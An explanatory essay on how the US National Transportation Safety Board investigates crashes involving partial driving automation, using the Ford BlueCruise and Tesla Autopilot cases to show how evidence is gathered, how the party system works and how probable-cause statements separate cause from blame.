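# How crash investigators divide responsibility between automation and humans, and what an AI incident board would need

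## What a transport safety board decides and what it leaves to others

A transport safety board is a public body that investigates accidents in order to prevent new ones. It establishes what happened and why, and asks others to make changes, but it has no power to recall a car, prosecute a driver or award money to a victim. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, does this work for every mode of transport. Its cases now include crashes of cars that were steering themselves while a person in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road. The board has the awkward task of explaining such a crash without deciding who is at fault.

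The NTSB says Congress requires it to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, but only "significant events" on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines and in commercial space flight. For roads, the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) specifies "selected highway accidents", which the board examines in cooperation with state or local authorities. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the agency takes on about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, and about 60 accidents in all other modes combined. The board also hears appeals from pilots and mariners over action against their certificates, a court-like job that has little to do with explaining accidents.

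The board chooses which road crashes join that short list. The regulations let it take up any transport accident it judges to be catastrophic or to involve a recurring problem, so it presumably favours crashes that its staff expect to learn from. Its few automated-driving cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often such cars crash.

### From facts to recommendations

In March 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit two stationary cars on a Philadelphia highway, and two people died. The driver was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. The NTSB chose to investigate this crash, and its work illustrates the four things an investigation produces: facts, findings, a probable cause and recommendations.

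NTSB investigators first gather facts by visiting the scene, collecting records, interviewing people and recovering data. They can issue subpoenas and, under what the board calls the party system, enlist companies and agencies that know the equipment. These outsiders may also propose findings, a probable cause and recommendations to the board, but they do not decide any of them. The NTSB (2024) reserves the analysis of the facts, the probable cause and the recommendations for itself in its August 2024 guidance.

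The staff derive findings from the facts, which are separate conclusions about what mattered in the accident and what did not. They then use the findings to draft a statement of probable cause, the board's formal answer to why the accident happened. The director of the relevant office can approve some reports. The board's members, five when every seat is full, vote on the others at a public meeting. In *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision*, chairwoman Jennifer Homendy (2026) described such a meeting as the first time that members and staff discuss the draft together. Three members sat that day. The board aims to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months, and the Philadelphia investigation took slightly longer.

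The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond to the stationary cars because of impairment from alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. The board attributed the distraction to "overreliance on and misuse of" the automation. It also listed contributing factors, which are conditions that made the accident more likely or worse. The driver was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and Ford had not adequately integrated its speed management system with its partial automation, so the car permitted that speed.

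The safety recommendations, which are formal requests to named bodies, come last. After the Philadelphia crash and a similar one in San Antonio, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation, the vehicle regulator and Ford for performance standards for partial automation, requirements to record crash data, better monitoring of drivers, and changes to BlueCruise. The recommendations are not binding. The Secretary of Transportation must respond to a recommendation within 90 days but can decline it.

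The board also does not work out whether its recommendations are worth their cost. When it was rewriting its procedures, the American Trucking Associations objected that regulators cannot adopt a rule that fails a cost-benefit test, so a recommendation without such a test will often not be acted on. In *Investigation Procedures* (2017), the NTSB declined to change its practice. It argued that its recommendations are often broad, while costs depend on the specific rule a regulator eventually writes, and that the calculation would delay urgent requests. This seems right as far as it goes, but it means that the board can ask for whatever it thinks would make travel safer, and somebody else has to decide whether to pay for it.

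### Cause without blame

Section 831.4 of the board's regulations keeps it away from questions of fault. It defines investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties", which the board does not conduct to determine "the rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity". The federal statute on agency hearings therefore does not apply to them. The interview rules also follow from this. A witness may bring one representative, who may be a lawyer, but that lawyer may not add to the testimony or argue for the witness's employer.

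Aviation applies the same principle internationally through Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which contains the accident investigation standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil flight. The current edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), sets the prevention of accidents and incidents as the sole objective of an investigation. Any proceedings to apportion blame or liability must be separate from the investigation. States must give the work to an authority that is independent of their aviation regulator. In March 2026, ICAO (2026) added standards against conflicts of interest.

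The annex defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that "led to the accident or incident". Contributing factors are those whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. ICAO adds to both definitions that identifying a cause or contributing factor does not imply fault or any administrative, civil or criminal liability. So under these definitions, a pilot's omission can be a cause of a crash even if no court would find that the pilot did anything wrong.

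The separation exists because investigators depend on people telling them things. If a pilot's statement to an investigator later appears in a criminal or disciplinary case, ICAO expects that pilot and others to be reluctant to cooperate next time, which would harm future investigations. Even a board with subpoena powers needs goodwill, because a subpoena only gets answers to questions that somebody thought to ask and won't get an engineer to volunteer a doubt that nobody knew he had.

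Annex 13 protects records such as cockpit voice recordings and witness statements, but an authority designated by each state may release them to a court if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to investigations. The authority must consider, among other things, whether the record points to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent. Annex 13 applies only to aircraft. The American regulation extends the no-fault rule to cars, and Congress has barred the use of the board's reports as evidence in suits for damages.

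### Five bodies, one crash

A transport safety board leaves much of the work after a crash to others. On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and drove into a brick house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Within about a month, five bodies had taken up the crash or had it pending before them.

The NTSB opened a safety investigation and released its first facts on 15 July. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver assistance system, and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%. The car was going faster than 70 mph when it crashed. The board still has to explain why the driver pressed the accelerator, and whether anything could have prevented the crash or made it less deadly.

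The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is concerned with the other cars of the same kind. It investigates whether a model has a safety defect and can order a recall. Condon (2026) reported in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that NHTSA had begun its own inquiry into the Katy crash, one of 46 such "special crash" investigations of Tesla's driver assistance and self-driving technology in a decade. A separate NHTSA investigation, into whether the system fails to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility, could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA can pursue it whether or not the software caused the Katy crash.

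Police and prosecutors ask whether somebody committed a crime, and only they can start proceedings that could lead to punishment. Notebookcheck reported that the Katy driver faces a manslaughter charge. In the Philadelphia case, according to Newsday, prosecutors charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and no trial date had been set when the NTSB announced its findings. The two kinds of inquiry can evidently run at the same time. Except where a crime is suspected, the NTSB has priority over other federal agencies' investigations and the first right to wreckage and witnesses. If a disaster proves to have been a criminal act, the FBI or the local police take the lead. No other federal or local agency may take part in deciding the probable cause.

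A civil court decides who owes money to whom. It acts only when somebody sues, and it can order a company or driver to pay even if no one has broken a criminal law. TTNews had reported a lawsuit against Tesla over the Katy death by the time the NTSB first released facts. The court will have to consider whether Tesla is liable, which the NTSB may not do.

The manufacturer also investigates. It can read the car's data and change the design, and it has an obvious interest in the findings. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the company's version on social media within days of the crash, about three weeks before the NTSB published anything about the pedal. The board's preliminary facts support what he said about the pedal. But TTNews (2026) summarised his post as a statement that the system "wasn't engaged", although the words it quoted from him were that the driver "manually overrode"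 it. The board's account is that the driver had engaged the system and then overrode it. The difference matters because the system's design is hardly relevant if it was off, but if the driver overrode it, one can still ask what a car should do when someone floors the accelerator on a residential street.

### Who is driving

How much of the driving a car does has a standard scale, which comes from the engineering body SAE International and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. The dividing line falls between Levels 2 and 3. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a system at Level 3 or above performs the complete driving task while it is in use. The lower levels are help for a driver. As NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* sets them out:

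| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Drives, and watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Drives | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives within a limited area | Rides |
| 5 | Drives everywhere | Rides |

BlueCruise and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are both Level 2, or partial automation. The word "drives" in the right-hand column is odd for this level. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an American public education campaign, gives the official wording for Levels 0 to 2, which is that you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". This makes more sense as an allocation of responsibility, in which the person answers for where the system moves the car. It is plainly false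 as a description of what the person is physically doing.

Responsibility is easier to divide at the ends of the automation scale, because a driver at Level 0 does all the driving and a passenger at Level 5 has nothing to supervise. At Level 2, a crash usually happens only when the system meets something it does not handle and the driver also misses it. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, the final report on the Philadelphia and San Antonio crashes, describes such systems as designed on the understanding that the driver does the rest of the task, including detecting hazards. The scale does not determine whether it is reasonable to design a car that relies on the driver in this way while giving the driver so little to do.

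Two car sites emphasized different causes in their headlines about the same NTSB findings on the BlueCruise crashes. The Truth About Cars ran *NTSB Blames Ford BlueCruise In Fatal Crashes, Asks For Federal Oversight*, while CarPro ran *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes* (2026). Both headlines had a basis in the findings, since the data from both crashes showed no braking or steering before impact by either the driver or the system.

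News coverage of the Katy crash also assigned blame, and did so sooner, while the NTSB still marked its facts as preliminary and subject to change. After an earlier Tesla crash in Texas, the NTSB (2021) had gone further and warned readers not to draw any conclusion about the cause from a preliminary report. Condon's story on Katy ran under a headline that the software "wasn't to blame", and Notebookcheck wrote that the findings confirmed that the driver "was responsible".

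The board's own wording helps explain why journalists report its findings as blame. The Philadelphia statement contains the words "failure", "misuse" and "inadequate", which are criticisms in ordinary English. The international federation of airline pilots' associations, IFALPA, thinks the problem is the word "cause", which in its view over-simplifies how accidents happen, and wants Annex 13 and all reports under it to use "contributing factors" instead. ICAO already lets states choose either term or both. But a sentence saying that Ford's design contributed to two deaths sounds much like blame under either term. The board must name causes without assigning blame, and most of its readers will not see the difference, so it matters a great deal which causes it names and which it puts first.

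## How investigators obtain the data from an automated vehicle

The causes the NTSB can name depend on what its staff can learn about the last seconds before a crash. When automation was involved, they need to know whether the system was on, what it detected and what information it gave the driver. Often only the manufacturer can read the records of this. The two Ford BlueCruise crashes of 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, illustrate what data investigators can and can't get.

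### The evidence from two Ford crashes

Police reached both scenes first, so the NTSB got much of its physical evidence from them. In San Antonio, a woman who had just swerved around the stationary Honda said that its tail or hazard lights were off, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. But police body-camera video showed a hazard light flashing when officers arrived, and a laboratory examination found a stretched filament in one of the Honda's bulbs. A filament stretches if it is hot at the moment of impact, so either the brake light or the parking light was on. Investigators also aligned laser scans of the two wrecked vehicles to work out how they had collided, but none of this evidence gave them information about BlueCruise.

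The next source is the event data recorder, which in these cars sits inside the module that controls the airbags. Police in both cities removed the module and read it themselves. It recorded the Ford's speed at impact, 74.7 mph in San Antonio and 72.4 mph in Philadelphia, and showed no braking or evasive steering in the five seconds before. The Honda, built in 1999, was too old for a download. The module in a Toyota Prius, one of the stationary cars in Philadelphia, held data from three events but not from this crash, because it could record only with the ignition on.

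The federal standard for these recorders is Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It does not require cars to have one, though NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of 2021 models do. It covers how the car moved around the time of a crash and requires no data about automation. In the San Antonio crash, the recorder showed a steady speed, no use of the pedals and small steering movements, which is about what it would have shown if the driver had been steering by hand with ordinary cruise control on. The NTSB could attribute those movements to the automation only because other records showed that BlueCruise was on. Ford's module also recorded that automatic emergency braking was enabled and never activated, which the standard does not require. That record does not show whether the sensors missed the Honda altogether or the system detected something and gave it too little weight.

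Investigators need the manufacturer's own logs for that. Each Ford had two other modules that stored data in the car, and was part of two "telematic" programs that sent data to Ford wirelessly.

| Source | What it keeps | San Antonio | Philadelphia | Who retrieved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | 5 seconds before impact, 5 or 10 readings a second | Recorded | Recorded | Police |
| Driver monitoring module | 5 seconds before and 1 after, 5 readings a second, one photograph | Recorded | Recorded | Ford, with its supplier |
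| BlueCruise module | 2 seconds before, 5 readings a second, one road image a second | Nothing | Recorded | Ford |
| Telematic One | One reading a second on roads approved for hands-free use | Ends 5 min 30 s before | Nothing from the trip | Ford |
| Telematic Two | An entry when the driver monitoring status changes | Ends 6 s before | Ends 23 s before | Ford |

The BlueCruise module from Philadelphia is the only one of these that shows what a car's sensors detected. Two seconds before impact, they detected a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and to the right. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, they detected no vehicle. At 0.4 seconds, they detected a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where emergency braking needed a 5.

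The same module in the San Antonio Ford recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had stopped it from saving the data, but the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards, so the car evidently still had some power. The NTSB could not determine the reason, and there is no record of whether or how the car's sensors detected the Honda.

NTSB staff removed these modules from the cars, but Ford retrieved and decrypted the data. Ford needed its supplier's help and a tool that is not on sale to do this for the driver monitoring module. The board wrote that without Ford's support, neither it nor the police could have determined even whether BlueCruise was on. Ford had chosen not to record some data, including whether the driver was using the cruise control that follows speed limits. The board later criticised how Ford had combined that feature with BlueCruise,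 though it could not tell whether the feature was on in either crash.

### Gaps in the images

The road-facing camera in the Philadelphia crash saved one image a second, at a resolution of 120 by 160 pixels. The Ford was travelling at about 71 mph, according to the module, and covered roughly 32 metres between images. The first image, taken two seconds before impact, shows vehicle lights or reflectors in the distance. The second shows a car about 30 metres away, and the third shows the moment of impact. The images don't show when, between the first and the second, the lights became recognisable as a car.

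The module's other readings came five times a second, or about every 6 metres, but they began only two seconds, or 63 metres, before impact. A car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stationary vehicles moments earlier. The recording was too short to establish whether that car had blocked the view of them until it swerved, which the board wanted to know because it would affect how long a driver or a sensor had to react.

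The camera facing the driver took a single photograph, two seconds before the crash. It showed her upright, with her eyes open, holding a barely visible dark object. The monitoring system classified her as looking at the road for the full five seconds and rated her as attentive with high confidence. Investigators then put someone in the same position in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system consistently classified this as looking through the windshield. So the log accurately records the system's classifications, but it can't establish where the driver was looking.

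Phone records might have helped, but the NTSB could not obtain the driver's phone and the state police could not download its data. In San Antonio, records for one of the driver's phones showed no calls or texts in the three hours before the crash. His second phone used an internet calling number owned by Google. Despite several subpoena requests, Google had provided no information by the time of the final report. Call and text records would be weak evidence of whether someone was looking at a screen.

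The San Antonio driver spoke to police at the scene and to Ford about two weeks later. He then declined, through a lawyer, to speak to the NTSB, so the board had to rely on the police video and, uncomfortably, the manufacturer's notes for the most important witness's account. He had told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", but the driver monitoring data recorded him as looking at the car's central screen for four of the last five seconds before the crash.

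### What the board can demand

In principle, the NTSB can obtain nearly all of this data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, its investigators may enter the property where an accident happened, take possession of wreckage and copy any relevant record, whatever its date. They can subpoena testimony, medical records and personal electronic devices. The board alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence or extracts data from it. In highway cases, any government agency that investigates the same crash must give its results to the board.

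But the board has to go to a federal district court to enforce a subpoena, and its right to decide how to extract data is of limited use without a tool that can read it. Even if a court ordered Ford to hand over an encrypted file, investigators would still need someone who knows how to open it and what the entries mean, and that person probably works for Ford.

The NTSB gets that person's help through the party system. NTSB's *The Party System* describes it as a way for an agency of about 400 employees to stretch its resources. The investigator in charge first chooses the parties, which must be organisations or people whose staff, activities or products were involved in the accident and who can supply qualified technical people. In a road crash investigation, nobody has a right to be a party. The parties in San Antonio were Ford and the city's police department.

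Each representative then signs NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which commits them to withhold nothing relevant and certifies that they are not taking part to prepare for litigation. Lawyers, including those for victims, and anyone who represents insurers or claimants cannot take part. The company can still use facts from the investigation in a lawsuit once the restrictions end. If it reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must tell the board and hand over the findings.

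The representatives work in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator and covering one aspect of the accident. Each group compiles notes that every member signs, and members who disagree with something write their objections into the notes. The NTSB group chairman then drafts a factual report. Members can comment on it, but it does not need their approval.

A party needs the investigator's permission to release a fact that the NTSB has not yet published, and it may not offer opinions about the accident until the board adopts its final report. To allow urgent safety work, the rules let a company tell its own staff what they need to know to fix a hazard and, with permission, warn operators who use its products.

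The parties stop taking part when the analysis begins, and any findings they propose go into the public docket. A company that expects a lawsuit has a motive to blame something else for the crash. Readers can discount that argument when the company files it under its own name, but they could not if the company had helped write the board's report.

### Tesla and the Mountain View investigation

Tesla broke the publication rule in 2018. On 23 March a Model X using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. A week later, according to Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018), Tesla wrote on its blog that Autopilot had been on, that Huang had received several warnings earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel for six seconds before the collision. The NTSB said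 it was unhappy. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter that the company releases critical crash data immediately and that "to do otherwise would be unsafe".

Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, explained the rules to Musk by telephone on 6 April, and Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party. Four days later Tesla issued another statement, saying the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention. On 11 April Sumwalt told Musk that the board had revoked Tesla's party status. In a letter the next day, published by the NTSB (2018), Sumwalt called the statement incomplete and analytical, and said it speculated about the cause.

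Tesla said that it withdrew, and that an agreement preventing it from releasing information for over a year was unacceptable. It also accused the board of caring more about headlines than safety and of releasing partial information itself. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reported that Tesla withdrew to pre-empt its removal. If so, Tesla's account and the board's are both roughly true.

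Tesla had a point about the delay, because other people were driving cars with the same system and a year is a long time to wait for news of a hazard. But the party rules already gave the company a way to send out safety information, and what it published on 10 April was mostly an argument about who was responsible. The board later found that Huang had been playing a game on his phone. Tesla was right that he was distracted, but it had ruled out every other explanation before the investigation could test any of them.

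Expulsion is an awkward punishment because the board also loses the help of the company's engineers. Sumwalt ended his letter by saying that the NTSB looked forward to continuing to work with Tesla on two other investigations.

### The people who know most have most at stake

A company can also follow every publication rule and still withhold information. Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) reviewed the NTSB's aviation investigations in *Safety in the Skies*, written for the research organisation RAND at the request of the board's chairman, Jim Hall. They judged that the party system works well in most circumstances "despite inherent conflicts of interest", but that these conflicts may damage the integrity of an investigation or appear to.

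The most damaging example at the time was TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 that crashed in 1996 and killed all 230 people aboard. Investigators wanted to know whether the air conditioning unit was so close to the centre fuel tank that it created flammable vapour. Boeing told them it had no studies on the matter, but it did have one, as Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) reported. Getting the study released took three years and required the help of a Senate subcommittee chairman and a freedom of information request. Boeing blamed a miscommunication between its commercial and military divisions. Even if that is true, the investigators were still misinformed. Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator, told Salon that he had met with deliberate delays, shading or misleading statements from party members "all the time".

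Hall had defended the system shortly before RAND published its review. He argued that the parties only help to gather facts and that their competing interests create "a healthy tension". He pointed out that Boeing itself had reported a fault in the 737's rudder system that cost well over $100 million to fix. In *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*, he says the premise is that everyone has "an overriding interest in safety". A lawyer for victims' families answered that the public should not have to depend on a defendant's good faith.

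The lawyer was hardly neutral, but he seems to have the stronger argument. Keeping companies out of the analysis doesn't protect against missing facts, since the board can only analyse what it has. The healthy tension also depends on which parties take part. After an airline crash, the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union can each check the others' claims. In San Antonio, the only party besides Ford was a police department, which could not dispute how Ford interpreted its own data. The NTSB had to challenge Ford's interpretation itself, and to some extent it did, when it noticed the flashing hazard lights and ran its own test with the phone.

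The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* noted in 2007 that some experts wanted the NTSB to get its expertise from government laboratories and universities instead. That could work for a broken rudder, but an outside laboratory would be no better able than the NTSB to open an encrypted Ford module. For cars, the remedy therefore has to include rules on what they record and who can read the data.

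### Nine years of asking for better records

The NTSB has been asking for such rules since 2017, after it investigated its first fatal crash involving partial automation, in Williston, Florida. It asked the Department of Transportation to define the data that investigators need, and it asked NHTSA to have new cars with automated control systems capture those data and make them readily available to investigators. It also wanted manufacturers to report crashes in a standard format, along with the miles people had driven with automation on, so that crash rates could be calculated.

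In 2021, NHTSA issued a standing order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes. They must report a crash if partial automation (Level 2) was in use within 30 seconds of it and somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or the crash involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. A separate requirement covers automated driving systems at Levels 3 to 5. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had five days after learning of a Level 2 crash to report it.

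A manufacturer may not learn of a crash for some time. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post by the driver on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB contacted it. Ford's telematic programs did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes and Ford reported 35. These counts are very weak evidence of which system is safer, because a company that collects less data from its cars learns of fewer crashes to report. Telematics was the source for 83% of Tesla's reports and for at most two of Ford's.

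In December 2024 NHTSA amended Part 563, the recorder standard, to require 20 seconds of recording instead of 5, and 10 readings a second instead of 2. For a car travelling at 71 mph, the old standard required a reading every 16 metres over the last 160 metres before a crash, while the new one requires a reading every 3 metres over the last 635. The amendment added no requirements about automation. A plan to consider adding them was on the government's regulatory agenda in autumn 2024, but NHTSA dropped it in 2025.

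In April 2026 the NTSB (2026) told the department and NHTSA that it had closed its three 2017 recommendations as "Unacceptable Action". It replaced them with two recommendations to NHTSA. One would require new cars with partial automation to notify the manufacturer of any crash the manufacturer must report. The other would amend Part 563 so that these cars record whether the automation was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and whether it had faults.

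The minimum list omits what the sensors detected and how confident the system was, which was the most revealing part of the Philadelphia record. It also no longer includes the request that the data be readily available to investigators. This second omission may matter less, because police could read the airbag module in both Ford crashes and might also be able to read automation data stored there.

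Europe already requires more than the United States. According to the NTSB, the European Union has required recorders in new passenger car models since July 2022 and in all new passenger cars since July 2024. They must capture the state of every safety and accident-avoidance system for 30 seconds before the triggering event. UN Regulation No. 160 sets the technical requirements. The rules cover the two components of partial automation, adaptive cruise control and automatic lane steering, though they do not name partial automation itself. For Level 3 cars with automated lane keeping, UN Regulation No. 157 requires a separate log of when the system was switched on or off and when it prompted the driver to take over. The NTSB called American inaction "alarming" because manufacturers already have to record such comprehensive data elsewhere.

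## How findings become a statement of probable cause

Once NTSB staff have recovered what data they can, they must reduce hundreds of pages of facts to a few sentences about why the crash happened. The analysis chapter of the NTSB's final report on the two Ford BlueCruise crashes shows most of the steps in order.

### From a timeline to a vote

Investigators build a timeline of the crash. In San Antonio, the road was straight and lit, and the stationary Honda was clearly visible from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A woman who had swerved around the Honda saw the crash in her mirror, 5 to 15 seconds later by her estimates. The staff used her account to rule out a "cut-out", in which a car close ahead hides an obstacle until the car swerves away.

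They also ruled out factors that played no part in the San Antonio crash: the drivers' licences, the Ford driver's experience with his car, his possible intoxication, the car's mechanical condition, the road and the weather. The evidence for some of these exclusions is stronger than for others. The weather was plainly clear, but the evidence that the driver was sober is a police officer's check at the scene, since Texas does not automatically require a blood test after a fatal crash.

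The staff examine the driver, the vehicle and the road separately and measure each against a standard. For the driver, the standard is an attentive person in the same seat. In the San Antonio crash, the car alerted the driver to look up at 29 seconds and again at 8 seconds before impact. The staff used these alerts and gaze data from the last five seconds to work out that he had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. They concluded that he had an adequate opportunity to see the Honda and at least start to avoid it.

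The board judged the automatic emergency braking by how such systems had performed in tests. American testers had tried them against a stationary car at no more than 25 mph, and European testers at up to about 50 mph. The board therefore called the braking's failure at highway speed "not unexpected". The staff excluded the road because it met current design standards.

For each factor that remains, investigators ask whether the crash would have happened, or would have been as bad, without it. The board reasons this way repeatedly in the BlueCruise report, though it does not state a formal test. For example, the staff calculated that a car going 62 mph must start braking 146 feet from a stationary vehicle to avoid hitting it. A car going 74 mph that braked at the same point would hit it at about 39 mph. Slowing to that speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less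 than 1%, according to a study the board cites. So emergency braking that worked at 74 mph might well have saved the Honda's driver, although the board calls the benefit speculative because the new federal standard does not say how much a car must slow down at such speeds.

Each line of reasoning ends in a numbered finding, and the BlueCruise report has 20. One is that the emergency services arrived promptly and were not at fault. Others concern things that could not have caused either crash, such as the fact that Ford's telematic programs do not transmit airbag deployments. The staff draft the probable cause from the findings that help explain why the crash happened.

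In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy said each member had studied the draft and met individually with the investigators before the public meeting. Members can still change the wording at the meeting before they vote. In this case, the causes in the NTSB's synopsis of the meeting match those in the final report word for word. Four members signed the report, and none attached a separate statement.

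The finished statement usually opens with the probable cause, and later sentences begin with "Contributing to the crash was" or something close to it. A factor in the opening sentence outranks one in a later sentence. Within a sentence, phrases such as "due to" and "stemming from" link the factors into a chain.

The board ranks some factors above others but gives no percentages, so a reader cannot tell how much more important it considers them. Even the board's press office can obscure the ranking. In the headline of its news release on the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB wrote that overreliance "contributed" to them, although the formal statements put overreliance in the probable cause of both.

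### Mountain View, clause by clause

The probable cause statement on the 2018 Tesla crash in Mountain View gives the car, its driver and two state agencies each a role in the crash. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, Walter Huang's Model X was heading south on US Highway 101 at 9:27 a.m. on 23 March, in the second lane from the left, with Autopilot on. The leftmost lane was about to split off as an exit. A gore area, the paved triangle where lanes divide, separated the two lanes, and a concrete barrier stood beyond it.

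The car moved left into the triangle. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*, the car accelerated to 71 mph and hit the end of the barrier. It then collided with two other cars and caught fire. Witnesses pulled Huang out before the flames reached him, but he died in hospital of injuries from the impact.

The board's statement of probable cause first named Autopilot steering the car into the gore area "due to system limitations", then the driver's lack of response. According to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*, investigators found that Autopilot had steered left towards the same area a few days earlier, and Huang had corrected it. He had told relatives that this had happened there several times.

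That history counts against both the car and the driver. It shows that Autopilot had a repeatable problem with this stretch of road, so the error belongs in the statement as a limitation of the system. It also shows that Huang had caught the error before and had a particular reason to be watching there, so the board needed to explain why he didn't catch it this time.

The board attributed this to distraction, "likely from a cell phone game application", and overreliance on Autopilot. Investigators had found that a strategy game called *Three Kingdoms* was active on the driver's phone during his commute. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2020) quotes the board's finding that the game had probably stopped him from recognising that Autopilot had steered into the gore area. The board's formal wording includes "likely", but its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, was less careful. ABC7 News' *Driver in 2018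 fatal Mountain View Tesla crash was playing video game* (2020) quotes him as saying that playing video games was "precisely what we found that this driver was doing".

The board next listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor, writing that it "facilitated the driver's complacency and inattentiveness". In a separate finding, the board warned that it expected the misuse of Autopilot to continue if Tesla did not add safeguards. A finding can therefore be a prediction as well as an account of the crash.

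The board does not explain why it ranks the monitoring below the phone game, but a possible reason is that better monitoring was the least certain to have prevented the crash. If Autopilot had stayed in its lane, there would have been no crash. If Huang had been watching, he would probably have corrected the steering, as he had before. If the car had monitored him better, he might have looked up, and then he might have corrected the steering.

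The barrier comes last. The end of the concrete had a crash attenuator in front of it, a cushion that collapses on impact and slows a car more gradually. On 12 March, eleven days before Huang's crash, a Toyota Prius had hit the attenuator at more than 75 mph and left it useless. According to NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019), the Prius driver survived with a broken finger and a small tear in his aorta.

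The Prius hit the same attenuator faster than the Tesla did, but data from its recorder showed that its driver experienced much lower forces, because the attenuator still worked and slowed the car more gradually. Investigators rarely get such a good comparison, and although the vehicles were different, it is strong evidence that a working attenuator would have reduced Huang's injuries. A working attenuator could not have kept his car in its lane, so the board listed the damaged one as contributing to the severity of his injuries, not as a cause of the crash.

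The staff then investigated why nobody had replaced the damaged attenuator. The California Highway Patrol attended the Prius crash but did not report the damage to Caltrans, the state's transportation department, although its policy required it to. Two Caltrans workers noticed the damage on 20 March, and their supervisor had them put out cones and a barricade. The supervisor was short of staff, had storm patrols to cover for the next two days and had no spare attenuator. A neighbouring depot had two, but both were reserved for other places and the supervisor needed permission to use them. Caltrans installed a new one on 26 March, three days after Huang died.

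Caltrans's manual allowed a week for such a repair. If the Highway Patrol had reported the damage at once, the repair would have been due before Huang's crash. But Caltrans might well have missed the deadline. When someone died at the same spot in November 2015, the attenuator had been out of order for more than 45 days. After another collision in January 2017, Caltrans did not repair it until April.

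Investigators found no other case in three years of the Highway Patrol failing to report damage at that location, so the board's final statement cited the patrol for one failure to report. But it cited Caltrans for "systemic problems" in making timely repairs.

All five board members agreed on the cause of the crash, but accounts of their decision differed. According to a summary on JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, the investigation put "most of the blame on the driver". The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported that the findings placed "significant blame on Tesla". The board had listed the system first and the driver second in one sentence, joined by "and", and had not said whether the order mattered.

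### Where the design stood in other crashes

In May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, and a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the underside of its trailer, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007*, NHTSA's inquiry into the crash, reported that the car gave no warning and did not brake, and that Brown did nothing to avoid the truck. CarAdvice's *Fatal Tesla Autopilot crash due to ‘over-reliance on automation, lack of safeguards’* adds that the NTSB considered that Autopilot had worked as programmed, because Tesla had not designed it to recognise a truck crossing from a side road.

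The NTSB listed the truck driver's failure to yield first, "combined with" Brown's inattention due to overreliance. The truck driver refused to be interviewed, Good Morning America reported, so investigators did not know whether the driver had seen the car. They could still establish that the truck had turned across the path of a car with the right of way. Even so, *NTSB* (2017), in the trucking magazine Overdrive, said that Brown was "mostly to blame" and that the truck driver shared some of the blame.

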